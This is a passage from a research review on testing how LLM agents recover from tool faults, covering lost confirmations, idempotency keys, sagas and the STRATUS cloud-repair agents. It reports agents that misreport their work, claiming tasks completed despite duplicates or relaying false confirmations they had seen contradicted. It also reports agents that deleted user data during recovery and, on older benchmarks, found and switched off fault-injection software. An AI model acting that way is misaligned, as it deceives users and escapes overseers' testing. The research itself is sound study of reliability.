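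In the replays, automatic retries raised the number of timeout scenarios the weakest agent passed from three in ten to all ten. No safeguard did much for outdated data, where the agent still passed only three or four in ten. Asking an outdated source again produces the same outdated answer. The exact percentages matter less than the pattern, which agrees with ToolMaze, because each type of fault had only ten scenarios, every scenario had a single fault, and Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves.

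### The same error, delivered differently

An agent's response to an explicit error depends partly on how its software passes the error on. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They kept the wording of the error fixed and varied its place in the conversation. In the usual arrangement, the model sees the error only as the tool's reply. In another, the software leaves the failed call in the history and adds a message in the user's turn that repeats the error and specifies the kind of response needed, such as retrying the same call.

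On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, the added message raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Some of this gain comes from the advice in the message, since telling a model to retry makes it more likely to retry. But when Woo and colleagues kept the advice identical, placement still changed what the models did. Llama models often failed to stop after an error they could not fix when the software deleted the failed call from the history, and leaving the call in place avoided this.

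The method needs an error message. Woo and colleagues found no measurable gain on the 24 tasks of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, which mix visible failures with silent corruption.

The results of Woo and colleagues also conflict with the idea that agents retry too much. After a transient error in the ordinary arrangement, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. In the MCP-Injector transcripts, by contrast, agents retried permanent errors until they ran out of turns. The studies used different models, and Woo and colleagues examined only the next step, while Iannillo and colleagues examined whole runs. Testers can't assume either behavior, so each agent needs to be tested with both a fault that a retry fixes and one that it doesn't.

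Retrying can also cause harm. Woo and colleagues point out that an action may have taken effect even if the call timed out, so retrying an order may place it twice.

### Do larger models cope better?

The title of the MCP-Injector paper claims that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance". Under faults, the 120B model finished 91.1% of its runs and the 20B model finished 95.6%. This gap is weak evidence for the claim because it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.088) and was already half as large when all tools worked. Almost all of the larger model's unfinished runs hit the time limit. It also wrote longer outputs and made more tool calls, so it met more faults per run. When it finished under faults, its answers scored higher than the smaller model's (3.68 against 3.26).

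Iannillo and colleagues rely more on comparing the share of its fault-free score that each model kept. The difference between the two models was almost exactly zero, but the 95% interval runs from 39 percentage points worse for the larger model to 37 points better. With an interval that wide, and only two models from one family, we can't rule out that size helps.

ToolMaze suggests that recovery from faults improves with model size, but slowly. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. Six models is a small sample for this fit, and they came from four developers, so they differed in more than size.

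Even frontier models failed most ToolMaze tasks with faults. Without the warning, GPT-5.5 completed 31% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 22% and the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro 31%. With the warning, the three proprietary models completed between 42% and 46%, and DeepSeek 41%. High ability did not protect a model from faults. Sonnet had the best score of all nine models when tools worked, but the lowest of these four when tools failed and it had not been warned. Developers have released stronger models since ToolMaze appeared in June 2026, so the absolute scores are probably too low for current ones.

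The framework around the model may matter as much as the model's size. In the MCP-Injector experiment, agents built on LangChain lost the least performance. The evidence is borderline, with *p*-values of 0.048 and 0.074 for the two comparisons and no correction for testing both. Agents built on one of the other frameworks also made many more tool calls and encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain.

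AgentChaos (2026), a toolkit that corrupts the replies an agent receives from its language model instead of those from its tools, provides some independent support. In tests of five agent systems with four models and 65 fault settings, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by up to about 50 percentage points. The ranking of the agent systems was the same for all four models. The paper also reports that persistent faults eliminated the advantage of the better designs. If that holds for tool faults too, the MCP-Injector experiment may understate the differences between frameworks, because 91% of its faults were permanent.

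### What the agent had seen before it went wrong

He and colleagues built SSCBench to find out whether an agent that passes on a false reply had already seen evidence against it. In the airline task described earlier, where the tool confirms a flight change that it never made, two runs can go like this:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool reports success | The tool reports success |
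| 2 | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed | The agent reads the reservation, which is unchanged |
| 3 | The agent reads the reservation, which is unchanged | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed |

A test that looks only at the outcome gives both runs the same mark. Two moments separate them.

After the fault, first use is the first message, tool call or handoff that depends on the affected fact, whether or not the agent gets the fact right. Looking the fact up does not count. First use comes at step 2 in run A and at step 3 in run B.

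Counterevidence arrives at the first step where the agent's visible history contains enough to contradict the false reply. Information that only the tester has does not count. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the reply, concern the same reservation and the same request, and be something the injected fault cannot affect. Counterevidence arrives at step 3 in run A, after the agent first uses the false reply, and at step 2 in run B, before the agent uses it.

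He and colleagues ran 1,191 trials with five model configurations. They injected a fault only where the same configuration had solved the task without one, and where the agent could have found the contradiction before first using the faulty result. Their main analysis of the airline fault covers 141 runs. The agent relied on the false confirmation in 101 of them. In 57 of those 101 runs, it never saw the unchanged reservation. It saw the reservation before first using the confirmation in 17 runs, and only afterwards in 27.

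The headline rate of 101 in 141, or 72%, therefore combines runs in which the agent did not check the record first with runs in which it read the record and disregarded it. Adding up the results for the five configurations gives 57 runs in which the agent saw the unchanged reservation before first use, and it went wrong in 17 of them, or 30%. It went wrong in all 84 remaining runs, where it had not yet seen the contradiction, so most of the failures came from not checking. A rule that forces the agent to read the record after each change would address the first problem but not the second.

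GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation before first use in all 29 of its runs and went wrong once. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not read it in any of 30 runs and went wrong every time, so its results don't show whether it would have heeded the evidence. DeepSeek's smaller flash model read the reservation in time in 25 of 30 runs, but still relied on the false confirmation in at least 13 of those 25. The two DeepSeek models therefore need different repairs, which a single failure rate would not show.

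Small details of the test can change these results. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs with a reread fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and none of those 18 runs had a reread before first use. Agents relied on the false confirmation in all 115 runs, up from 76.

In another fault, the tool moved a passenger's return date earlier, so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same record. The agent used the wrong date in all 149 runs. This is stronger evidence that the agent disregarded contradictions, because the false reply itself contained the conflicting dates.

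A test that scored only the agent's last statement would favour runs in which the agent checked late, even though those customers had already heard something false. In 27 airline runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation only after first use, and in 26 of them it had stopped claiming by the end that the flight had changed. In another 17 runs it had seen the reservation beforehand, and 14 of those ended with the false claim uncorrected. Because taking back a statement does not change the booking, He and colleagues want testers to report prevention, correction and repair separately.

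### What a sound fault test must record

A fault test supports a claim about an agent only if its records let somebody else rule out the alternative explanations. They should contain at least the following:

- The exact fault, the calls it affected, and whether it occurred at all. In the MCP-Injector experiment, 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on met none, often because the agent made no tool call. Leaving them out turns a 60% fall in score into 67%. Testers can't count on working out the fault afterwards: in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), the best model identified which of ten faults had struck in only 24.8% of cases from the logs of a run.
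- A run of the same task by the same configuration without the fault. Otherwise an agent that could not do the task in the first place looks fragile.
- What the right response would have been. The tester should write down beforehand whether a retry could work, whether another tool was available, or whether the agent should have stopped.
- The steps of first use and of the arrival of counterevidence. People should check a sample by hand. In SSCBench, three reviewers agreed on the exact step of the first error in 84 of 86 runs where all of them had located one. The best automated method found it in 45 of 88. Another, which had a description of the fault, flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had in fact avoided the error.
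- The state of the outside system at the end, read from the database and not from the agent's closing message.
- The number of different tasks and the number of repetitions of each, as separate figures.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends written acceptance criteria for each failure scenario, covering which fallback should start, how much loss of service is acceptable and how long recovery may take. For the purchasing agent, a criterion might say that if the price tool returns nothing for a minute, the agent places no order that depends on the missing price, tells the manager within five minutes, and resumes without duplicating orders once the tool is back. AWS also advises running fault-injection experiments at least monthly. If an agent's model or prompt changes more often, testing after each change is safer.

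## The lost confirmation: duplicate, missing and orphaned orders

It is hard for an agent to resume without duplicating orders when it doesn't know which ones went through. Suppose the purchasing agent orders ten cases of olive oil for 480 euros, and no reply arrives before the time limit. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the order got lost on its way to the supplier, the supplier accepted it but the confirmation got lost on the way back, or the order is still in a queue and will take effect a few minutes later.

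*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes an incident on 1 May 2026. A service received a request and started the work, but a relay in front of it returned an error to the sender. Eight seconds later the sender submitted the same request again. The same day, the engineers added a cache that recognises a request repeated within 30 seconds and returns the original response.

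### Three ways to guess wrong

An agent that acts before it knows the outcome has three options, and Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, name an error for each:

- The agent sends the order again. If the first one took effect, the shop gets twenty cases and two bills.
- The agent assumes success. If the order never arrived, the shop runs out of oil while its records show a delivery on the way.
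- The agent cancels and requests a refund. If the supplier never received the order, it may refund 480 euros that the shop never paid. If the order is still in the queue, the supplier finds nothing to cancel, and the oil arrives anyway.

Trofimov and Novikov count a blind refund as an error even when it turns out to be right, because the agent was guessing. A refund tool that looks up the payment and issues the refund only if the payment exists removes the need to guess. The agent can also wait or ask somebody, which creates no wrong order but leaves the shelf empty if the order was lost.

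Even a low rate of lost confirmations adds up. Assume that the shop places 40 orders a month, that 1% of them take effect but lose their confirmation, and that the agent always retries. If the losses are independent, then

P(at least one duplicate in a month) = 1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

That is one month in three, with nearly five duplicates expected in a year. The 1% is an illustration, and a shop would have to measure its own rate.

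### Keys, ledger and reconciliation

A request is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. "Set the standing order to ten cases" is idempotent, but "send ten more cases" is not. A supplier can make the second request safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label identifying one order. If a request arrives with a key the supplier has already processed, the supplier returns the first result and ships nothing more.

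The key works best together with an action ledger, a durable record of what the agent's software has tried to do, and with reconciliation, the check of the supplier's records. For the olive oil, the three fit together like this:

1. Before sending anything, the software writes a ledger entry with the order, a new key and the status "in flight".
2. It sends the order with the key.
3. The supplier stores the key, creates the order and replies. The reply gets lost, and perhaps the agent's computer crashes as well.
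4. After the timeout or the restart, the software finds an entry that is still in flight, so it knows that this order is uncertain.
5. It asks the supplier for the order with that key. If the order exists, the software marks the entry as complete. If the supplier can rule out that the order exists or will still take effect, the software sends it again with the same key.
6. If the supplier's answer settles nothing, the entry stays open. The software can resend with the same key, provided the supplier honours keys, or ask a person.

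The check in step 5 has to cover the whole order. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) points out that checking only whether something exists lets partial results through, such as an order where the supplier recorded six of the ten cases. The paper's check can return true, false or unknown, and the agent retries only if it returns false.

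Sometimes checking does not resolve the uncertainty. *FinalityBench* (2026), a payments benchmark, contains pairs of cases that look identical when the agent must decide. The status check returns "unknown" for both, but one payment will settle and the other will fail permanently, so an agent that guesses gets one of the two wrong.

A key prevents duplicate orders only while the supplier keeps it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for business software, keeps results for 24 hours by default. If the purchasing agent retries a Friday order on Monday, a supplier using that default treats it as new. The supplier must also reserve the key while the first request is still pending. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a service that compares new requests only with completed ones, so a retry can overtake the original and both take effect.

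Software could also calculate the key from the content of the order, so that identical orders always get the same key. But a shop may really want ten more cases, and its second order would then be treated as a duplicate. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, checked this method against recorded agent runs. Content-based keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 runs in which agents did harm while recovering from an error. They would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 runs, most of which had done no harm. Mansoor and colleagues add a time interval to the calculation, so that next week's order gets a new key. But if the software recalculates the key for each attempt, a retry just after the interval ends also gets a new key and could place the order twice.

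### When the order is still in the queue

Checking the supplier's records before resending is the obvious precaution, and it fails if the order is still on its way. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score each decision against every situation that would have looked the same to the agent. Applied to the olive oil, when a first check has found nothing, the number of orders that exist in the end is:

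| What the agent does next | First order never arrived | First order still in the queue | First order recorded but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resends with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Assumes success | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the matter open | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the original key gives one order every time. The last two rows have the same counts, but an agent that leaves the matter open has at least told somebody that the order is uncertain. Liu and colleagues also mark a retry without a valid key as unjustified, even if it succeeds, unless the agent had proof that the first attempt had ended and changed nothing. A test that counted only duplicates would miss unjustified retries that succeeded by luck.

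Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking can close this gap. An agent without keys that always gets the oil ordered within an hour, even when the first order never arrived, must resend within that hour. If the first order did arrive but sits in a queue for two hours, the agent sees the same thing during the first hour as it would if the order had been lost. It therefore resends, and both orders later take effect. Waiting helps only if the supplier guarantees a maximum time in the queue.

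Li measured how much this matters with LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for jobs such as billing, email and support tickets. The study graded 25,930 runs with nine recent models against a record of what had happened. When only the confirmation was lost, the six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in flight, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, with GPT-6 Astra doing best at 25%. When the network delivered one request twice, so that the agent saw no error to react to, the rate was 74%.

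These percentages come from runs in which Li injected the fault, so they don't measure how often real requests get stuck. The low figure is also partly due to the instructions, which asked for every action to happen exactly once. When a follow-up test removed that sentence, the duplicate rate on faults that a check could have resolved rose from 29% to 51% for the two weaker models, but only from 4% to 7% for the frontier models.

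Some agents waited before resending, but all 123 that waited at least a minute still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using records that show new entries after a known delay. They counted this delay from the error message instead of from when the order took effect, which they couldn't know. Software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right when every request took 90 seconds, but software that waited an hour got only 84% right when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

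A way to check can even make things worse. Frontier models duplicated 28% of actions without key support that they could look up immediately, but only 13% of those they could not look up at all. With no record to consult, they usually asked the human operator. With one, they trusted it. (These rates average over several faults that included the request in flight.)

Li then gave every action a key and changed nothing else. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried in-flight requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

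Models don't always handle keys correctly. In RetryBench, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 decisions when the prompt showed no other key. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it reused the valid one in 10 of 40 decisions. With the same invalid key labelled "Alternative key string", it did so in 39 of 40. Two larger models from the same family made no mistakes. In a pilot of 17 runs by Trofimov and Novikov, the open model gpt-oss-20b generated a new key whenever it rewrote its code. Both tests are small, and Li's agents did much better, but there is little reason to leave the choice to the model, because the software around it can create one key per order and attach that key to every attempt.

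The same software can also cause the problem, because many programs retry automatically after a timeout, before anything reaches the model. When Li switched on such retries, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The shop's owner might not find out from the agent either, since the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

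### Testing each safeguard separately

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, November 2026) tested what happens when one of these safeguards is missing. Xu injected ten classes of fault into software that carries out an agent's actions, including crashes before and after an action took effect, lost or delayed replies, duplicate deliveries, disk errors and tampering with the records. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on a Windows computer and a Linux computer. A separate database recorded every real effect, so the result did not depend on the agent software's own record of what had happened.

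The full version had keys, a ledger, reconciliation and sealed evidence (a tamper-evident record of each action). Three simpler versions had neither keys nor a ledger that could suppress repeats. In 200 comparable trials with crashes and repeated deliveries, the full version never repeated an effect, while each simpler version repeated effects in 117.

The simpler versions would have done worse without a check built into one of the three test actions. In a supplementary experiment with lost and delayed replies, they repeated every new alert and every ticket update, but never a change to a case's status. The target system changed the status only if the case still had the old one, so it refused the second request. A supplier could use the same check by accepting "raise the order from zero to ten cases" only while the order is at zero. Xu counted a repeated ticket update as a duplicate even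 though the ticket ended up the same, so the counts measure repeated operations, not damage.

Removing reconciliation showed that keys alone are not enough. In 100 trials, the software crashed after the action had taken effect but before the ledger recorded it as complete. Without reconciliation, the software repeated no actions but could not determine the outcome of any trial. With reconciliation, it determined every outcome. The shop would get one delivery either way, but without reconciliation, staff could not confirm it until the van arrived.

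Removing the ledger and the functions tied to it left orphaned effects in all 170 relevant trials, meaning the target had carried out the action but the agent's software had no final record of it. For a shop, an orphaned order is a real order that its own records don't account for. There were no orphaned effects with the ledger in place. The removal also reduced successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. Xu removed four functions at once, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

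The safeguards slowed the software to about a seventh of its original speed, from 20.6 to 3.0 actions a second on Windows and from 319 to 42 on Linux. A shop with 40 orders a month would not notice, but an agent that makes thousands of small changes might. The full version also did not mark an action as complete without its evidence. When Xu made evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Someone has to decide in advance whether an agent should stop when it cannot record evidence or carry on without it.

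The study is a single-author preprint without peer review, and Xu holds a patent on a related design. Each trial ran on one computer against a target that Xu had built to honour keys, so the absence of repeats shows that the mechanism works when the target honours them. The trials also reused 96 model responses from only 24 cases. Even if all 24 are independent, finding no repeats rules out only failure rates above about 12%, by the calculation in the first section. The Linux trials used the same inputs as the Windows trials, so they are not a replication.

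### Eight ways for the outside world to end up wrong

An agent can leave an unwanted order behind even when no confirmation is lost and every tool works as it should. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 euros in parallel. Both bookings succeed, which puts the trip 100 euros over budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has paid 900 euros for a flight they no longer need.

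Trofimov and Novikov sort such outcomes into eight anomalies:

| Anomaly | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice | A key that the supplier honours |
| Missing effect | The agent closes an order whose payment never went through | A reliable way to look up the outcome |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent triggers a refund without knowing whether it paid | Looking up the outcome before the refund |
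| Uncompensated residue | The trip is off, but the flight remains | A cancellation that works, or a hold in place of a purchase |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before the approval, which a manager then denies | Holding the letter until the decision |
| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that another branch of the work has since released | Tracking which actions depend on which |
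| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible updates to the same file | A mediator that puts the updates in order |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over who sees the offer, and when |

The first three come from not knowing an outcome, the next three from the order of steps within one job, and the last two from other parties. The scheme doesn't cover planning errors, such as booking the wrong city.

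The shop can prevent some of these on its own. Its software can hold a letter until a manager approves it. In the trip example, the agent could have asked for both prices before booking anything, if the airline and the hotel offer quotes. But Trofimov and Novikov identify four situations in which software on the agent's side is not enough:

- If the supplier offers neither keys nor a reliable status lookup, the agent can't both finish the job and be sure of avoiding all of the errors above.
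- If two agents make conflicting changes that nobody can undo, only something that controls access to the shared resource can prevent the conflict.
- If an outsider has acted on an offer, withdrawing it does not undo what the outsider did. A supplier might have turned away another customer to keep the goods free. The agent can only prevent this by not showing the offer too early.
- If a job needs two irreversible actions at different companies, a crash between them leaves one done and the other not. Both companies would have to support a preparation step, in which each promises to complete its part before either goes ahead.

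They derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work. The first agrees with Li's proof.

MCP lets a tool have four optional labels, which indicate whether it is read-only, destructive, idempotent or in contact with the outside world. On 27 July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools from the 4,838 servers in the official MCP registry that responded. Overall, 74% of the tools had at least one label, but a single publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and had filled in all four labels on every one. Among the other publishers' tools, 53% had at least one.

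Even a complete set of labels would not help much with the lost confirmation. The idempotent label marks calls that are safe to repeat, but it supplies no key for calls that aren't. No label covers looking up an outcome or undoing an action. The census does not show how many tools would pass a test, because Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of them, and a tool can accept keys even if its labels don't mention them. For the purchasing agent, somebody would have to read each supplier's documentation and then place the same order twice in a test account.

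### Sagas and compensation

If an agent has taken real actions and can't finish the job, it needs a way to undo them. A database can discard an unfinished transaction as if it had never begun. That works for systems the shop's own engineers control, but the shop can't roll back an airline's systems. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for long jobs of this kind. A saga splits the job into small steps, each complete in itself, and pairs every step with a compensating action. If step three fails, the software compensates step two and then step one, in that order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

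Classical sagas assume that a programmer knows the steps beforehand, whereas an agent picks them as it goes. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, therefore build the saga from a log while the agent works. RAC sits between the agent and its tools and records every call. When a call fails, it goes through these steps:

1. If the error looks temporary, RAC retries with growing pauses.
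2. If that fails, a language model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that fails too, RAC works backwards through the log and calls the compensating tool for each action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". It takes the details it needs, such as the booking number, from the earlier replies.
4. RAC tells the agent what it has undone, and the agent continues from there.

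RAC relies on pairs of tools in which one undoes the other. A developer can specify the pairs, or the tool's publisher can add them to its MCP description using an extra label that Perera and colleagues propose. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to identify them.

RAC did better than leaving recovery to the model in tests with failures that the instructions had not mentioned. In one test, an agent had to schedule jobs on machines that broke down permanently, so the right response was to give up and leave nothing behind. RAC succeeded in all three runs. An ordinary agent using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded in none, even with recovery instructions in its prompt. SagaLLM, an earlier system that has a language model plan the whole job and its compensations in advance, succeeded in two. When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits on planning rounds and text,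 it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

A harder test had the agent book separate flights for three people. The third booking was certain to fail, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in none of three with the stronger GPT-5.4. Three runs each are too few to conclude that the stronger model is worse, but they show that rollback can fail even in a simulation built to test it. Perera and colleagues suspect that models made up details. In these tests, a language model had to find the compensating tools by default, so pairs written by a developer might have worked better.

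### Where compensation fails

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or buying a non-refundable ticket. RAC assumes that a tool without a known compensating action has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error for every such tool would block harmless ones, such as printing. But RAC would also treat an email that tells a supplier to start production as harmless. A safer default for a purchasing agent would be to ask for approval before any outside action that the shop can't reverse.

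RAC also rolls back everything or nothing. If the third traveller's flight is unavailable, it cancels the first two travellers' flights as well, even if they would have been happy to fly without the third. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future work.

When a confirmation is lost, RAC can cause the problem it is meant to clean up. The timeout looks like a temporary error, so RAC first retries the request, and it adds no idempotency key. Trofimov and Novikov therefore list RAC as offering no protection against duplicated effects, missing effects or orphaned compensation. The confirmation of a compensating action can also be lost. If the shop requests a refund and hears nothing, it faces the same three options again, so refunds and cancellations need their own keys and ledger entries.

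Agents that clean up without knowing what took effect also do harm in practice. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov examined recorded runs, mostly in a simulated shopping app, in which an agent's own code failed partway through without any injected fault. In 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, some actions had already taken effect when the code stopped, and 30 of the recoveries did harm that lasted to the end of the run. Weighted to represent all the recorded runs, the estimate is about one recovery in four, with a 95% interval from 16% to 34%. Many of the runs came from models released before 2025, so current agents may do better.

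Two thirds of the harmful recoveries were duplicates. In the other ten, the agent deleted user data or took a wrong action it had not taken before, such as ordering the wrong product. Content-based keys would have caught all the harm in at most two of those ten. In three recoveries, gpt-oss-20b emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the agent started. A ledger of the agent's actions would have shown which items the agent had added, and a limit on deleting anything else would have protected the rest.

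## Agents that repair cloud services and undo their own changes

A company that runs an online service can often return its own servers to an earlier state, whereas a shop can't roll back its supplier's systems. Companies already sell agents that diagnose and repair online services. These repairs are well suited to studying rollback because testers can deliberately break a copy of a service, for example by giving one program the wrong network port, and measure the service's health before and after a repair. A bad repair can also make the problem worse, as when an agent changes the wrong database setting and takes down a website that was only slow.

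The test services in this section run on Kubernetes, widely used software that manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes runs each program in small units called pods. Engineers describe the state they want, such as three copies of the booking program, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the cluster until it matches. This makes many changes easy to undo, because software can save the old description and reapply it later.

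### How STRATUS works

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) divides the repair job among four agents. A detection agent looks for signs of failure and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, and neither has permission to change the cluster. A mitigation agent plans and carries out the repair. If the repair fails, an undo agent reverses it. Ordinary program code decides which agent runs next, so the mitigation agent and the undo agent never make changes at the same time.

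STRATUS records each change on a stack, together with the state needed to reverse it. The undo agent reverses the most recent change first, as in a saga. Suppose the mitigation agent raises a program's memory limit from 1 to 2 gigabytes and then from 2 to 4. The undo agent would set the limit back to 2 gigabytes and then to the original 1. Undoing the changes in the opposite order would leave the limit at 2 gigabytes.

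STRATUS refuses commands that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also blocks commands that open an interactive session, which an agent can't operate. With GPT-4o as the model, 10.5% of commands would otherwise have left the system hanging.

### The no-regression rule

Chen and colleagues call their safety rule transactional no-regression. It measures the severity of a state *s* as

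μ(*s*) = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service agreements (promises about response times, for instance) and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive. If the whole service is down, the severity is infinite.

Each repair attempt is a transaction of at most 20 commands:

1. The mitigation agent records the starting state, *s*_pre.
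2. It runs its commands, which lead to a new state, *s*_post.
3. If the service is not completely down and μ(*s*_post) ≤ μ(*s*_pre), the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores *s*_pre.

If the severity is *b* when the first attempt starts, it can't be above *b* when any attempt ends. An attempt that is kept leaves the severity no higher than before, and an attempt that fails the check is undone, which returns the system to its earlier state. The next attempt therefore also starts with a severity of at most *b*.

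The check comes at the end because a good repair may temporarily make things worse. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent moves programs off a faulty machine, and the severity rises from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. In another, an agent installs a faulty program version, the severity rises from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

The service's customers still experience the 30. Chen and colleagues' proof covers only the states that other agents see between transactions, not what customers experience during one. The 20-command limit doesn't restrict how long a transaction can take either, since one command may take a second and another several minutes.

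The rule also keeps changes that achieve nothing, because a change passes if severity stays the same. An agent could therefore accumulate useless changes.

### A failed repair and its retry

Chen and colleagues published the log of a run on a hotel-booking application. The testers had removed the application and reinstalled it without its storage classes, which tell Kubernetes what kind of disk space to provide. Its databases could not start, and all 117 requests in the first health check failed. The run then went as follows:

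1. The mitigation agent found a database waiting for a storage class named "geo-storage" and created one. It specified Amazon's disk service, although the cluster used local disks.
2. The database kept waiting, and the health checks kept failing.
3. The undo agent took the only entry off the stack and deleted the new storage class.
4. On the second attempt, the mitigation agent restarted an unrelated service, which did not help. It then listed the available storage classes and saw that they used local disks.
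5. It created "geo-storage" again, this time with local disks, along with five other missing classes.
6. After a wait of five minutes, all the test requests succeeded.

The second attempt depended on undoing the first. Users cannot change the disk provider of an existing Kubernetes storage class, so a leftover "geo-storage" class would have blocked the correct one.

But under its formal rule, STRATUS would probably have kept the mistake. The wrong storage class fixed nothing but does not seem to have made anything worse, so the severity would have been the same before and after. The log shows no severity score, and STRATUS undid the change because the health checks failed. In this run, it followed a policy of undoing any attempt that does not solve the problem, which is stricter than the formal rule and helped here.

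### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which inject faults into running cloud applications and ask an agent to repair them. The table shows how many problems STRATUS solved with GPT-4o:

| | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Retries with undo | 9 | 9 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |

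On AIOpsLab, retrying barely helped without undo, because each new attempt started with the changes from the last failed attempt still in place. AIOpsLab's own agent, also using GPT-4o, solved six of the 13 problems. It took less than four minutes on average, while STRATUS took more than 13 minutes.

On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the failing pods cleared the alert, because the injected fault did not carry over to the new pods. A wrong setting in a real service would usually remain after a restart. The agent also noticed many of its mistakes, such as naming a program version that did not exist, and corrected them on the next attempt.

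The measured benefit of undo is therefore six problems on one benchmark. STRATUS solved nine of the 13 problems with undo and three without it, which is borderline evidence if we treat the two sets of runs as independent (*p* ≈ 0.05 by Fisher's exact test). Results on these problems also vary with the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. When Chen and colleagues raised it, the full system's success rate fell from 69% to between 33% and 56%. The storage-class run shows clearly how undo can help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Undo also doesn't make up for a weak model, since STRATUS with GPT-4o mini solved only three of the 13 problems.

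### Harder faults in SREGym

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on STRATUS, built *SREGym*, a benchmark of 90 problems, and tested newer models on it. SREGym hides the fault-injection software, which agents on the older benchmarks could find and switch off. It judges a repair by the live state of the system, so clearing an alert is not enough.

SREGym can also add noise in the form of brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself. Each agent attempted every problem three times. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are general coding agents.

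| | Repaired | Repaired, with noise | Diagnosed and repaired | Diagnosed and repaired, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's top repair rate in tests without noise. But STRATUS led Claude Code with the same model by only three percentage points in those tests, and with noise it fell 15 points behind. Its health checks may partly explain why only its repair rate fell so far. If an unrelated alert goes off just as a repair attempt ends, a system that relies on alerts may undo a good repair. The agents' tendency to chase the first plausible anomaly, which was sometimes noise, doesn't explain the difference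 because they all shared it.

Agents often repaired a service without understanding what was wrong. When STRATUS with Sonnet misdiagnosed a failure in the runs without noise, it still repaired the service 62% of the time, but it needed an average of 3.8 attempts, compared with 1.9 after a correct diagnosis. An agent that misdiagnoses a failure therefore depends more on being able to undo its failed attempts.

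Thirteen of the problems involve either faults that the older benchmarks lack, such as failing disks, or several causes at once. STRATUS with Sonnet repaired 83% of the problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, 59% of the new ones, and 31% of the new ones with noise. In one problem, a disk intermittently returned read errors. In three runs each, STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application's code, and neither examined the disk.

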